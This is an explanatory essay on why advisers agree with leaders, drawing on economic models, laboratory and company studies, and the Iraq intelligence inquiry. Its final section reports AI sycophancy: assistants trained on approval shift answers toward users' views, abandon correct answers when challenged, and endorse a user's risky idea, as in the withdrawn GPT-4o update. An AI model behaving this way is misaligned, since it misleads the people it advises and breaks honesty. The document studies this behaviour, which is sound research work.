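A newcomer who does not know how good he is may therefore agree with the leader at first, then start to contradict her once experience shows him that his judgement is sound. He may also have to revise his own earlier advice. Li (2005) studied advisers who know their own ability and report more than once as their evidence improves. If talented advisers also improve faster, a change of mind can be a sign of talent, while mediocre advisers tend to repeat their first report. If the leader asks for an early report, mediocre advisers may misreport their later, better evidence to stay consistent with it.

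## Choosing who advises: advocates, dissenters and loyalists

If a leader cannot find a contract that keeps her advisers honest, she can still choose different advisers. She might hire two people who want opposite decisions, or one person who thinks she is wrong. Economists have worked out when such choices improve her information and what their drawbacks are, and have also found some good reasons for her to prefer people who agree with her.

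### Paying people to take sides

In many countries, a criminal court hears from a prosecutor who looks for evidence of guilt and a defence lawyer who looks for evidence of innocence, though neither's main job is to find the truth. Dewatripont and Tirole (1999) explained in *Advocates* why an organisation might want to gather information this way even if the people it hires have no stake in the outcome.

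Their explanation depends on how the organisation can pay investigators. In *Sequential Advocacy*, Beniers, Dur and Swank (2003) restate the model and point out that a decision is easier to verify than the information behind it, so the leader has to base an investigator's pay on what she decides.

Suppose a firm is deciding whether to raise its price, cut it or leave it alone. There may be a good argument for raising it and another for cutting it. If the leader hears only one of them, she follows it. If she hears both, they cancel out and she leaves the price alone, as she does if she hears neither. Looking for either argument takes an investigator effort worth 1,000 and succeeds 40% of the time.

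Suppose a leader is deciding whether to raise a price, lower it or leave it alone. She can't usefully pay a neutral investigator for leaving it alone, because he could earn that money by doing nothing. So she offers him a bonus if the price changes. But once he has found a good argument for raising it, looking for an argument for lowering it can only lose him the bonus, since the two together could persuade her to leave the price alone. If he is free to stop after finding one argument, no bonus based only on her decision can make him look for both.

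A bonus can work if he has to commit himself to both searches at the start, but it must be large. The price changes 40% of the time if he makes one search and 48% of the time if he makes two. The second search takes effort worth 1,000 and raises his chance of a bonus by only eight percentage points, so the bonus must be 12,500. He then earns 6,000 on average for effort worth 2,000. If each search succeeded at least half the time, a second one would not improve his chance of a bonus.

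Now suppose she hires one person to argue for a higher price and another to argue for a lower one, and pays each of them only if she decides his way. An advocate wins if he finds his argument and his opponent doesn't. If x is the chance that a search succeeds and K is what it costs, the bonus he needs is

bonus = K / [x(1 − x)]

In this example, an advocate is paid about 4,167 if he wins. Each advocate wins 24% of the time, so he earns 1,000 on average, which just covers his effort. The leader gets the same information for 2,000 instead of 6,000. *Partisan Advocates* adds that people who already believe in their side are cheaper to hire than impartial ones, especially when the leader asks them to argue opposite cases.

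The saving shrinks when evidence arrives at different times. If one advocate finds his argument early, the other can at best bring the decision back to no change. To keep him searching, the leader has to pay him for no change too, but then he may also be paid when nobody finds anything. Suppose each advocate can search twice, the argument he is looking for exists 80% of the time, and each search has a 50% chance of finding it if it exists. Under the pay rule that Beniers and colleagues derive, he gets 6,000 for a win and 3,000 for no change, and on average he makes 1,400 more than his effort costs him.

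Beniers and colleagues suggest letting the advocates work in turn, as when a spending ministry makes its case for a larger budget before the finance ministry looks for cuts. The leader can set the finance ministry's reward after seeing the spending ministry's evidence. This removes the surplus pay if each side searches once, but the decision takes longer or rests on less research.

An advocate's pay does not depend on the leader's initial opinion, so he has no reason to guess it and repeat it. But the model also assumes that nobody can forge or conceal evidence. Real advocates can often do both, and paying them to win gives them a reason to. *A Case for Competition in Information Provision* (2026) concludes that opposed advocates can improve a decision-maker's information when there are strong enough limits on misrepresentation, but that the benefit is "not automatic". In *Competition in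 Persuasion*, Gentzkow and Kamenica (2011) also find that competition can increase or reduce what persuaders reveal, depending on what evidence each can produce.

### An adviser who expects something different

Advocates need a bonus because they don't care about the decision. Che and Kartik (2009), in *Opinions as Incentives*, studied an adviser who works without a bonus because he thinks the leader is mistaken. The two have the same goals and would make the same choice if they both knew the truth, but they start with different prior beliefs, and each knows what the other believes.

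Suppose the leader must set a project's budget. She and her adviser each have a loss equal to the square of the gap between the budget and the true cost. She expects a cost of 10 million and he expects 12 million, and each thinks their own estimate has an error variance of 4. The adviser can try to obtain a survey with the same error variance. If he gets one, he can show it to her or hide it, but he can't alter it.

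Both would give the survey half the weight. If it came in at 14 million, she would budget 13 − 1 = 12 million and he would want 13 million. The survey therefore cuts their disagreement from 2 million to 1 million. If he always showed it to her, this is what he would expect to gain:

less uncertainty: 4 − 2 = 2

persuasion: 2² − 1² = 3

An adviser who agreed with the leader would gain only the 2. The adviser who disagrees expects the survey to come in at about 12 million and raise the leader's budget to 11 million. The leader expects it to come in at about 10 million and persuade him of her view. They can't both be right, but his expectation is enough to make him work.

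But he will not show her every result. If the survey result is 8 million, she will budget 9 million, while he will want 10 million. He would do better to say that he found nothing, so that she keeps her budget of 10 million. He would still show her a result of 4 million, because even he would then want a budget of only 8 million.

She knows this, so she becomes suspicious when he shows her no survey. If she thinks he had an even chance of getting one, she then lowers her budget to about 9.7 million, and he hides any survey result between about 5.4 and 9.4 million. Her suspicion gives him another reason to get a survey, since finding nothing now moves the budget away from what he thinks is right. In the example this is worth about another 1.3 to him. Che and Kartik call it the motive to "avoid prejudice".

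Hiding surveys makes the dissenter much less useful to the leader. In the example, a dissenter who gets a survey half the time is only as useful to her as a like-minded adviser who gets one 39% of the time. But the like-minded adviser has less than a third of the dissenter's incentive to look. If the effort needed rises with the square of the chance of success, he will get a survey at most 16% of the time, so she should hire the dissenter.

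Che and Kartik proved that, in their model, some disagreement between a leader and her adviser is always better than none. When the difference of opinion is small, the adviser hides very little, and the leader gains more from the extra work he does to persuade her than she loses from what he hides. If his effort were fixed, she would do best with an adviser who agreed with her completely. The benefit of disagreement also disappears if she lets him make the decision, since he then has nobody to persuade.

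Very strong disagreement with a leader can discourage an adviser from looking for evidence. If she tends to ignore surprising evidence, or takes it as a sign that he is incompetent, he expects her to dismiss whatever he finds. Denisenko, Hafer and Landa (2024), in *Competence and Advice*, give another reason to be cautious about choosing dissenters, which is that an adviser who dislikes the policy a leader would adopt may choose not to gather information for her.

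The division head who always wants a larger factory does not have the same motive to persuade, because he does not expect the evidence to favour him. But an adviser with both a biased preference and a different opinion can be useful. Suppose the adviser who expects a cost of 12 million also always wants a budget 1 million below his own estimate. Once a survey arrives, this thrift exactly cancels his remaining disagreement with the leader, so he wants the same budget as she does and shows her everything. He still gains 3 from getting a survey, compared with 2 for a like-minded adviser. The leader would need some luck to find an adviser whose two biases cancel exactly.

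As evidence for their theory, Che and Kartik offer a simple regression in which the US Supreme Court's majority opinions are longer when more justices dissent. The justices may work harder when they have opponents to answer, but difficult cases would also produce more dissent and longer opinions.

The theory also leaves out the leader's power over the adviser's career. Under a pay scheme like the one in Prendergast's model, a dissenter would conform too. Hiring one helps only if he can still dissent safely.

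### Playing devil's advocate

A leader whose staff all agree with her plan could appoint one of them to argue against it. She can't hold his dissent against him, as she might a real dissenter's, because she asked for it. But if he would argue against the plan whatever he knew about it, she learns no more from his opposition than from a yes-man's agreement. She can learn only from his arguments and evidence.

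Che and Kartik think a devil's advocate can also make other people work harder, but only if they don't know his real opinion. If they know he agrees with them, they don't need to persuade him. But if they suspect he means what he says, they have to take the opposing view seriously and try to change his mind.

Experiments suggest that appointed critics help, though less than people who actually disagree. Charles Schwenk's 1990 meta-analysis of laboratory studies found that people made better decisions after hearing a devil's advocate than after hearing only an expert's recommendation. In *Productive Conflict in Group Decision Making* (2002), Schulz-Hardt, Jochims and Frey compared appointed critics with real disagreement by putting 201 employees and managers into groups of three to work on a business decision. In some groups all three members had privately favoured the same option beforehand,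 while in others one had favoured a different option. Some groups of each kind also used a devil's advocate.

Schulz-Hardt and colleagues measured whether groups choosing further information to read preferred material that supported the option they already favoured. Real disagreement reduced this bias more than a devil's advocate did, partly by making people less confident. Hearing the same opinion from several yes-men, by contrast, makes a leader more confident.

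In 2001 the psychologist Charlan Nemeth and her colleagues tested whether a more convincing devil's advocate could work as well as a real dissenter. They compared a person who really held a minority view with three kinds of devil's advocate, who differed in what the group knew about their own opinions. The real dissenter led people to produce more and better solutions than any of the three. This suggests that keeping a devil's advocate's opinion secret isn't enough to make them as useful as a real dissenter.

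In these experiments nobody's career depended on what they said. In a firm, where the leader is also the boss, a real dissenter might keep quiet where an appointed one would speak, so the results could differ. An appointed critic is probably the better choice if the alternative is silence. If someone in the room already disagrees, the leader would do better to ask that person.

### Orders that need willing hands

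A subordinate can influence a decision without giving any advice. In *Optimal Dissent in Organizations*, Landier, Sraer and Thesmar (2005) modelled a leader who has the evidence and chooses a project, and a manager who has to carry it out without having seen the evidence. The manager can't overrule the leader but can deliberately work slowly.

An invented example shows why this might be useful. Two projects, A and B, look equally promising, and the leader learns which is better. With full effort from the manager, the better project succeeds 90% of the time and the other 60%; half the effort halves these chances. The leader prefers A, so a success with B is worth only two thirds as much to her. The manager has a favourite too. On that project, his effort as a share of full effort equals the chance of success he would expect with full effort. On the other project, he makes only two thirds of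 the effort this rule would give.

If A is his favourite as well, she chooses A whatever the evidence favours, because she can count on his enthusiasm. If B is his favourite, B gets so much more effort that she chooses it whenever the evidence supports it:

| Manager's favourite | Success rate when A is better | Success rate when B is better | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, like the leader's | 67.5% (she chooses A) | 45% (she chooses A) | 56% |
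| B | 54% (she chooses A) | 81% (she chooses B) | 68% |

Landier and colleagues find that disagreement can prevent bad decisions and also make the leader's orders more credible. Both effects occur in this example. When the leader orders a manager who prefers B to work on A, he can infer that the evidence favours A, so he makes 60% of full effort. If he thought she had chosen A only because she liked it, he would make 50%.

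However, this manager never works as hard on A as someone who liked it would, so A succeeds less often when it is the right choice. The leader also gives up her favourite half the time. By her own reckoning she is slightly worse off with him, although the firm has more successes, so the owners may have to appoint him for her. If her evidence were worthless, his reluctance would do no good and would only reduce A's success rate from 56% to 38%.

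### What a leader gains from agreement

These costs are one reason to want a team that thinks alike. Eric Van den Steen, an economist who had described the persuasion motive in 2004, set out the advantages of shared beliefs in *Culture Clash* (2010). People who share a leader's beliefs need less monitoring, put more effort into carrying out decisions and coordinate faster. They also communicate more and waste less time lobbying. In the budget example, a like-minded adviser shows the leader every survey he gets, so if he shows her none, she knows he has none.

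Van den Steen also found that shared beliefs lead people to experiment less and collect less information. Agreement is therefore most useful when the leader already knows roughly what to do and needs it done quickly, and more dangerous when her plan is wrong. Members of a like-minded team differ from yes-men because they say what they believe, but they may have little reason to check those beliefs.

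An adviser may also share a leader's beliefs because they rely on the same sources. Park and Squintani (2024), in *The Choice of Political Advisors*, consider a leader who can consult an adviser with views close to her own, a more biased adviser with better or more independent information, or both. If the closer adviser has read the same reports as she has, he may tell her nothing new, even if he is honest. She may learn more from the other adviser, even though she has to allow for his bias.

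A ruler who fears a coup has another reason to avoid the best-informed adviser. Egorov and Sonin (2011), in *Dictators and Their Viziers*, argue that competent advisers are more dangerous because they are better at judging when a plot will succeed. Suppose a ruler is weak enough to overthrow 30% of the time, and an adviser would gain as much from joining a successful plot as he would lose from joining a failed one. If he can't tell whether the ruler is weak, he stays loyal, because a plot has only a 30% chance of success. If his judgement of the ruler's strength is right 60% of the time, a plot against a ruler who looks weak to him has a 39% chance, so he still stays loyal. If his judgement is right 90% of the time, that chance rises to 79% and he joins.

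In this example the ruler is safe from any adviser who is right less than 70% of the time. A stronger ruler, whom plotters could overthrow only 10% of the time, would be safe from anyone who is right less than 90% of the time. Egorov and Sonin therefore expect weak dictators in particular to surround themselves with mediocre people. Such a ruler gets bad advice because he chose advisers who don't know much, even if they don't flatter him or shade their reports.

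Loyal advisers may withhold information to protect a leader. *Why organizations fail* (Garicano and Rayo, 2015) describes subordinates who conceal compromising facts so that nobody can later blame their boss for having known them. One example is the American "enhanced interrogation" programme, in which officials appear to have deliberately kept the president ignorant of details that might have compromised him.

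## What experiments and studies of companies show about human yes-men

Economists' models give several reasons why a sensible adviser might agree with a leader against his own judgement, but they don't show how many advisers do this, or why. Laboratory experiments can help answer these questions, because the experimenter can record a person's opinion before he hears the leader's, vary his reward for agreeing, and see whether his opinion changes. Companies rarely have any record of what an adviser thought before he heard the leader's opinion.

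### Changing an opinion to please a manager

In *Ingratiation*, Robin, Rusinowska and Villeval (2014) give the full results of the experiment for which they devised their conformity index. They asked 500 students in Lyon to rate, from 1 to 100, how much they liked a painting and a piece of reggae, and how much they supported a carbon tax and legal status for illegal immigrants. The students then played in groups of three workers and one manager. Each worker answered two quiz questions, and the manager gave one worker 10 points and the other two 5 each. The extra 5 points were worth 28 cents. The manager earned a fixed sum whatever she decided, and she could look at the workers' scores, their opinions, both or neither.

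Each worker learned the manager's opinion on one of the topics. In one version of the game he could then privately change his own before she saw it. In another he could also change it, but a random draw decided who got the 10 points, so agreeing with her could not earn him anything. Among workers whose first opinion differed from the manager's, this is what happened:

| | Manager decides the pay | Chance decides the pay |
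|---|---|---|
| Moved towards her opinion | 56.6% | 31.6% |
| Kept his own | 37.2% | 60.0% |
| Moved away from hers | 6.2% | 8.5% |
| Average conformity index | 0.42 | 0.19 |

Robin and colleagues conclude that most of the conformity was strategic. That is roughly right for how far people moved, since the index more than doubled when the manager decided the pay, but less accurate for how many people moved. Nearly a third of workers moved towards the manager's opinion when they had nothing to gain, perhaps because they weren't sure what they thought of the reggae or simply like to agree. The reward can explain only the further 25 percentage points who moved when the manager decided the pay, so counting every change of opinion as ingratiation would overstate it more than twofold.

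Workers changed an opinion less often if they had said it mattered a lot to them, and those who did badly in the quiz moved slightly further. Men and women did not differ significantly. Conformity was about 13 percentage points higher on immigration than on music, but mainly among workers who were more conservative than their manager. Robin and colleagues suggest that these workers may have feared disapproval or cared less about consistency. Each worker was asked the immigration question three times, and 31% moved towards the manager every time while 15% never did.

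Managers rewarded agreement, but less than ability. When workers could not change their opinions, the worker whose opinion was closest to the manager's, out of three, was 22.5 percentage points more likely to get the higher payment, compared with 32 points for the worker with the best quiz score. Managers discounted agreement when they knew that workers could change their opinions, but not completely. Having the closest opinion then raised a worker's chance by 9.7 percentage points, which was worth about half a point per round, or less than 3 cents. When the experimenters charged a full point for changing an opinion, workers conformed less.

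The manager had no financial reason to reward agreement, and she could not judge a worker's general knowledge from his taste in reggae. Robin and colleagues think managers simply favoured people who thought as they did. This supports Rusinowska and Vergopoulos's assumption that leaders simply like agreement, more than Prendergast's theory that agreement earns money because it is a sign of careful work. When the manager's own pay depended on the workers' scores, she gave more weight to ability, but agreement still helped. Robin and colleagues compare this with a field experiment by Bandiera and colleagues, who found that managers on a fixed wage favoured workers they had social ties with, whatever their ability. A more accurate quiz, with four shared questions instead of two separate ones, did not improve the most able worker's chances, so firms may not be able to cure favouritism through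 better measurement.

An engineer who would slightly misstate his opinion of a painting for a few cents might still refuse to misreport the cost of a bridge, because more is at stake or because someone may find out.

### Experts whose ability is on trial

Renes and Visser (2024), in *Strategic Expert Committees and the Markets That Assess Them*, tested what people do when others judge their ability without ever learning whether they were right. Of the 282 participants, most of them students in Rotterdam, half formed two-person committees and the other half rated them. Each committee had to accept or reject a project that was equally likely to gain 110 points or lose 120. Each member had a two-thirds chance of being competent. A competent member's evidence was always correct, while an incompetent member's was no better than a coin toss. Nobody knew who was competent, but if the two members'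 evidence conflicted, at least one of them was not.

When a committee's evidence conflicts, accepting the project loses 5 points on average, so the committee should reject it. But accepting it makes both members look able, because outsiders will suppose that they both saw good news. According to the theory, committees whose pay depends on their ratings will accept about a third of such projects, and committees whose pay does not will reject them all.

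Both kinds of committee accepted such projects about equally often, partly because some people like to take risks. But the ratings changed how committees talked about their decisions. Members had to state how confident they were. When ratings affected pay, 71% of the statements that raters saw were "very confident" and 3% expressed doubt, compared with 28% and 8% when ratings did not affect pay. Yet in the private chat before the decision, where members shared the same interests, they misreported their evidence to each other in fewer than 1% of cases.

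The raters allowed for boasting. Saying "very confident" rather than expressing doubt raised a member's rating by about 33 points out of 100 when ratings did not affect pay, and by about 22 when they did. The ratings were right on average in both cases. But by a standard measure, they contained less than a quarter as much information about members' ability when members had a reason to boast. As in the example of the analyst who guesses his leader's valuation, discounting removed the bias but did not restore the lost information. The experiment supports the reputational theories more strongly as an account of what advisers say than of what committees decide.

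That experiment had no leader whose opinion an adviser could agree with. Renes and Visser describe a 2023 experiment by Meloso and colleagues that comes closer to the case of a leader with strong views. An adviser who wanted to seem well informed reported to someone who later learned the truth. The adviser was more likely to report honestly when the truth was more uncertain beforehand, as Ottaviani and Sørensen's theory predicts. Renes and Visser also cite Fehrler and Hughes, who found that committees made worse decisions when outsiders could watch them deliberate, because members became unwilling to change their minds.

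### Whether employers pay for good impressions

The worker in Prendergast's model studies his superior's opinion because he trusts the firm to pay him according to it. *Worker Empowerment and Subjective Evaluation* (MacLeod, Valle Lara and Zehnder, 2020) examines what happens when the employer is free not to pay, using four experiments with 852 participants in Lausanne. A worker chose whether to work hard, which cost him 10 points, and the employer got a rough impression of the result. She could then pay him a bonus of 50 points or keep it.

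In the first experiment, employers paid the bonus after only 25% of good impressions and 5% of bad ones. At those rates, hard work raised a worker's expected bonus by between 3 and 4 points, far less than it cost him. Workers still chose to work hard 40% of the time.

In another version, a worker who felt cheated could spend some of his own money to reduce the employer's earnings. Employers then paid 42.6% of bonuses instead of 14.3%. But many of them seem to have paid just to avoid conflict, since they now also paid after 29% of bad impressions. Workers still didn't earn enough extra from hard work to cover its cost, and they chose it only slightly more often, 47.5% of the time. The conflicts cost more than the extra work brought in, though the fall in total earnings was small enough to be due to chance.

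Neither promises nor a code of conduct solved the problem. In the second experiment, workers could announce their plans, and when they were able to retaliate, 79% promised hard work but only 58.5% delivered it. In the third, both sides signed a code of conduct under which the bonus should follow the employer's impression, but most then ignored it. The fourth experiment added a complaints procedure, which required workers to declare that the employer had broken the code before they could retaliate. Nobody checked the complaints or penalised false ones, but workers now tried significantly harder and total earnings rose.

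In these experiments, MacLeod and colleagues tested an assumption that Prendergast's theory needs, that employees expect to gain something from making a good impression. The workers never gave advice, so they had no chance to become yes-men. Where managers often keep the bonus whatever they think of the work, the bonus gives an adviser little reason to conform. An adviser who conforms anyway may be hoping for a promotion, or may be afraid.

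### Agreement as a route to the boardroom

A chief executive can help someone get a valuable reward, a seat on another company's board. In *The Other Pathway to the Boardroom*, Westphal and Stern (2006) surveyed managers and chief executives at large American companies about flattery, agreement with the chief executive's opinions, and personal favours. They found that managers who did more of these things could win board seats without the elite education and social connections that usually help. According to Kellogg Insight (2008), women and members of ethnic minorities did not receive equal treatment in the selection.

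Westphal and Stern followed this with a survey of 760 outside directors, people who sit on a company's board without working for the company. They asked each director how he behaved towards other directors and how they behaved towards him. According to Stanford Social Innovation Review (2007), the norms of these boards include deferring to the chief executive's judgement. Emerald's *Conformity, flattery, and favors, more than competence, make for influence* reports their conclusion that the most efficient way to gain further appointments is to ingratiate oneself with the directors who control them, "while avoiding involvement in decision control". Shareholders rely on directors for that control, so these appointments reward agreement from people whose job is to question management.

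A chief executive might recommend someone who agrees with her because agreement makes him look competent, as in Gentzkow and Shapiro's model, or because it makes her like him. Liking seems the better explanation. Gordon's 1996 review of 69 studies found that flattery and agreement made people better liked, while efforts to look competent did not.

Liking may also explain why leaders discount agreement less than the models assume. Psychological research suggests that people readily recognise ingratiation towards others but are slower to see it towards themselves. Mays, in *Corporate Sweet Talk*, reports that in a 2010 study by Stern and Westphal, flattery led to board seats only if the person flattered did not recognise the motive. By contrast, the leader in Prendergast's model knows the motive, as the managers in Lyon did when they discounted agreement.

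Some flatterers may not recognise their own motive. The University of Michigan describes a later study by Westphal of directors who, before a meeting, thought about what they had in common with a high-status colleague. Their liking and admiration for him rose sharply just before the meeting, and he liked them in return. A director who prepares this way may sincerely agree with his colleague by the time he speaks.

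The main weakness of the evidence from companies is that honest agreement and conformity look the same from outside. A manager who agrees with the chief executive about strategy and later gets a board seat may have won the seat by flattery, or he may have good judgement and deserve her recommendation. The experimenters in Lyon could separate the two because they had recorded everyone's first opinion and had a comparison group with nothing to gain. No survey of directors has either, so researchers can only ask the people who agreed whether they meant it, and rely on them to answer truthfully.

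### Praise and failing strategies

For *Set up for a Fall*, Park, Westphal and Stern (2011) wrote to the chief executives of 1,350 American companies with sales above $100 million and used the answers of 451. They also received answers from 3,135 directors and top managers who dealt with them. Over the previous year, the average colleague had slightly exaggerated the chief executive's strategic insight in a compliment 3.6 times, and had voiced agreement with a view on strategy that the colleague did not completely share 3.3 times. Chief executives with high social status received more of both, especially from colleagues with less status than themselves.

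Park and colleagues measured a chief executive's overconfidence by comparing his rating of his own judgement and leadership with the average rating his colleagues gave him. The more flattery and agreement he received, the more overconfident he tended to be. The correlation was 0.24, so one accounts for about 6% of the variation in the other. When their companies were doing badly, overconfident chief executives changed strategy less over the next two years. The measure of change covered product range and spending on things such as advertising, research and equipment. Companies that changed less also tended to keep performing poorly. Henretty (2012) reports in *Mirror, mirror* that flattered chief executives of underperforming companies were up to 64% more likely to lose their jobs.

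These flattered leaders persisted even though they had apparently heard about as much bad news as anyone else. Park and colleagues asked how often the leaders' colleagues had given them bad news about performance, competitors, the industry and the opinions of outsiders, and found no significant relation between the amount of bad news and the amount of flattery. The flattered leaders were, however, surer that their strategy was sound. They resemble leaders who mistake repetition of their own views for independent evidence more than leaders whose advisers have hidden the truth.

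However, a count of the bad news people reported does not show what they said it meant, and Golikov too had distorted only the conclusion. One manager whom Park and colleagues interviewed had done something similar on a small scale. He congratulated a chief executive on leading his company through a difficult period, but said he didn't mention that the whole industry had been recovering at the time, which might have been the real reason the company came through.

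The study is stronger than most field research on yes-men because the researchers asked flatterers to report their own exaggerations and measured how strategy changed afterwards. The results also held when they allowed for how overconfident 313 of the chief executives had been a year earlier. But colleagues may not have separated exaggerated praise from sincere praise. Chief executives reported how often a colleague had complimented their insight, while colleagues reported how often they had done so with some exaggeration, and the two counts agreed very closely. Since a chief executive cannot tell which compliments are exaggerated, either nearly all of them were or colleagues counted every compliment. If colleagues counted every compliment, some of the praise counted as flattery was sincere.

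The flatterers were also mainly outside directors and managers at other companies, not the chief executive's subordinates. He did not set their pay, so they cannot have flattered him to earn the bonus Prendergast describes, which rewards matching a superior's estimate. They may have wanted his recommendation or his friendship.

### What employees keep to themselves

Subordinates can also conform by saying nothing. In a study published in 2003, the management researchers Frances Milliken, Elizabeth Morrison and Patricia Hewlin interviewed 40 employees about concerns they had not raised with their bosses. Some 85% remembered at least one occasion when they had felt unable to raise an issue they thought important. These issues included the competence of a colleague or supervisor and problems with how the organisation worked. Most often, they said they had feared that others would see them negatively,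 for example as troublemakers, and that this would damage relationships they valued. Others thought speaking up would make no difference.

These employees worried less about seeming incompetent, the reputational concern in the economists' models, than about seeming difficult. They had some reason to worry. The management researcher Ethan Burris reported in 2012 that managers judged employees who challenged existing practice to be worse performers than those who spoke up in support of it, and were less willing to back the challengers' ideas.

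Forty people are too few to show how common silence is, and someone who has kept quiet "at least once" may speak up most of the time. People may also prefer to remember that they kept quiet out of fear rather than because they didn't care enough. Still, the interviews cover a kind of conformity that surveys of flattery miss. When an employee keeps a doubt to himself, the leader has no exaggerated report to discount.

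### The inquiry into intelligence on Iraq

Official investigators can sometimes find out what subordinates believed at the time by reading their files and questioning them. In 2004 President George W. Bush appointed a commission, led by Laurence Silberman and Charles Robb, to examine American intelligence on weapons of mass destruction. It reported in March 2005 that, before the 2003 invasion, the intelligence agencies had been wrong in almost all their judgements about Iraq's weapons.

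One of those judgements was that Iraq had mobile factories for biological weapons. It rested largely on an Iraqi informant code-named Curveball, whose story turned out to be false. Some officers at the Central Intelligence Agency (CIA) had doubted him before the war. The commission criticised the agency's leaders for failing to pass these doubts on to policymakers, including Secretary of State Colin Powell, who used the story in a speech to the United Nations. Senior officials denied that anyone had clearly warned them, so the inquiry did not fully establish how far up the agency the doubts had reached.

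The commission found no evidence that political pressure had led analysts to change their conclusions, and all the analysts it interviewed said it had not. But it also found that they had worked in "an environment that did not encourage skepticism about the conventional wisdom". Analysts in such an environment might lean towards the expected answer without being ordered to, and without noticing. They might also have believed the conventional wisdom, as many people outside the American government did. Their testimony cannot show which of these happened. The commission had no mandate to investigate how the administration had used the intelligence.

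The inquiry did establish that analysts could be punished for disagreeing within the agency. After the invasion, some analysts in the CIA's centre for weapons intelligence argued that the centre needed to reassess its earlier judgements. According to the commission, they were right to raise the matter, and the centre forced them to leave. This happened after the war had begun, so it cannot explain the earlier mistaken reports. But it is direct evidence that analysts were punished for dissent, by their own managers rather than by the White House.

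## How AI systems trained on approval come to agree with users

The CIA analysts who questioned their centre's judgements about Iraq had managers who could force them out. An AI assistant has no job to lose, but it also tends to agree with the person it advises. Cheng and Reshidi illustrate this with two questions about intermittent fasting. When the user adds that fasting has a lot of scientific backing, the assistant replies that she is right and the evidence is encouraging. When she adds instead that it seems to be mostly a fad, the assistant replies that she is right to be sceptical and the case looks weak. Researchers call this sycophancy, an AI system's tendency to move its answers or tone towards the user's views beyond what the evidence supports. Most think it comes from preference training, in which developers shape the system's behaviour using people's judgements of which answer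 is better.

### How a small preference becomes an incentive

An AI assistant is a large language model, a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next word or piece of a word. *Don't Blame The Preferences* (Yang, Zehr and colleagues, 2026) describes three standard stages of training. The model first learns to predict the next word in an enormous body of text. Developers then train it on sample questions with good answers, so that it responds like an assistant, and finally put it through preference training.

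In its best-known form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), the model writes two answers to the same question and a rater picks the better one. Developers use many such comparisons to train a second program, the reward model, to predict which answer will win. The reward model gives every answer a score, and a logistic formula turns the difference between two scores into a probability:

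probability that A beats B = 1 / (1 + e^−(score of A − score of B))

The developers then adjust the language model so that its answers get higher scores. Some developers use a shortcut called direct preference optimisation, which applies the same formula to the comparisons without a separate reward model.

Suppose a user states a mistaken view along with her question. One answer corrects her, the other agrees with her, and raters choose the correct one in 45% of comparisons. A reward model fitted to these comparisons scores the correct answer about 0.2 lower than the agreeable one, because the difference in scores equals the log of the odds, ln(0.45/0.55) ≈ −0.20.

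Training on these scores does not produce a model that agrees 55% of the time. It pushes the model towards whichever answer scores higher, and usually only a penalty for straying from the model's earlier behaviour holds it back. If β is the strength of that penalty, training moves the odds of an agreeable answer towards

new odds = old odds × e^(0.2/β)

With β at 0.1, the odds that the model agrees with a mistaken user rise about sevenfold. If it agreed half the time before preference training, it would agree 88% of the time afterwards.

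The outcome depends heavily on how many raters can check the answer. Suppose those who can check it choose the correct answer 90% of the time, and those who can't choose it 40% of the time, because agreement sounds better to them:

| Raters who can check | Comparisons the correct answer wins | Its score minus the agreeable answer's | Agreeable answers after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | −0.41 | 98% |
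| 1 in 10 | 45% | −0.20 | 88% |
| 1 in 5 | 50% | 0 | 50% |
| 3 in 10 | 55% | +0.20 | 12% |
| 1 in 2 | 65% | +0.62 | 0.2% |

Training exaggerates the raters' majority view whether it is right or wrong. If three raters in ten can check the answer, rather than one in ten, the model ends up correcting most mistaken users instead of agreeing with them. Real training is more complicated because answers differ in many ways besides agreement and developers usually stop before the model reaches the limit.

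### From the first tests to the GPT-4o update

Ethan Perez and colleagues published one of the first systematic tests of this tendency in December 2022. According to *From Preference Data to Personalization* (2026), they found that larger language models more often repeated the answer a user preferred. Mrinank Sharma and colleagues followed in 2023 with a study of five assistants, published in final form in 2024. It found that the assistants gave biased feedback, dropped correct answers when challenged, and copied users' errors.

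Sharma and colleagues also looked for the cause in about 15,000 comparisons of the kind developers use in preference training. An answer that matched the user's beliefs was about 6% more likely to be preferred, according to the summary in *PARROT* (Celebi, Ezerceli and El Hussieni, 2025), which is close to the advantage in the example above. Training harder on such preferences increased the tendency to agree with users. On difficult questions about common misconceptions, the scores favoured the sycophantic answer in nearly half the cases.

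On 25 April 2025 OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, then the standard model in ChatGPT, and began withdrawing it three days later. Users had found it almost impossible to get the model to disagree with them. For example, according to LaMontagne's *AI Sycophancy*, the model would tell a user who described a risky business idea that it was a good one. OpenAI blamed this behaviour partly on giving too much weight to short-term feedback, such as users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of answers.

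In a second post a few days later, OpenAI explained that this feedback had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. The company's usual tests and a trial with a small number of users had both given good results. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy before release, and it released the model anyway.

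This is OpenAI's own account, which outsiders cannot check, but it is plausible. Users who press thumbs-up have often just stated their opinion and may be unable to check the reply, so they are probably worse judges of it than paid raters with instructions and time. If OpenAI is right, its earlier preference training had been limiting sycophancy, so such training can reduce it as well as increase it.

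### Agreement before preference training

Ye, Ibrahim and colleagues (2026), in *What Counts as AI Sycophancy?*, surveyed 106 researchers who had published on sycophancy or related subjects. Of these, 88.7% agreed that preference training is its primary cause. Yang and colleagues tested that belief on three small models whose developers had released a copy after every stage of training. They gave each copy three tests. One measured how often the model abandoned a correct answer when the user objected, and another how often it sided with the user's stated opinion, where 50% would be neutral. The third measured how often its advice validated the user, avoided direct guidance or accepted her assumptions. Averaged over the three models, the results in per cent were:

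| What the model does | After learning from text | After sample answers | After preference training | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abandons a correct answer | 68 | 55 | 52 | 52 |
| Sides with the user's opinion | 72 | 85 | 89 | 93 |
| Validates, avoids guidance or accepts assumptions | 47 | 78 | 79 | 78 |

Most of the agreement existed before preference training, which raised the score in only four of nine comparisons, by 4.2 percentage points on average. The sample answers seem to have mattered more. Yang and colleagues found a pattern in each model's internal activity that accompanies agreement, and measured how strongly the training material produced it. Sample answers and preference data produced it about equally, but the models were trained on between 7 and 43 times as many sample answers. The four collections with the strongest effect were all sample answers, and many of the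 highest-scoring examples featured named characters and words such as "glad" and "pleased".

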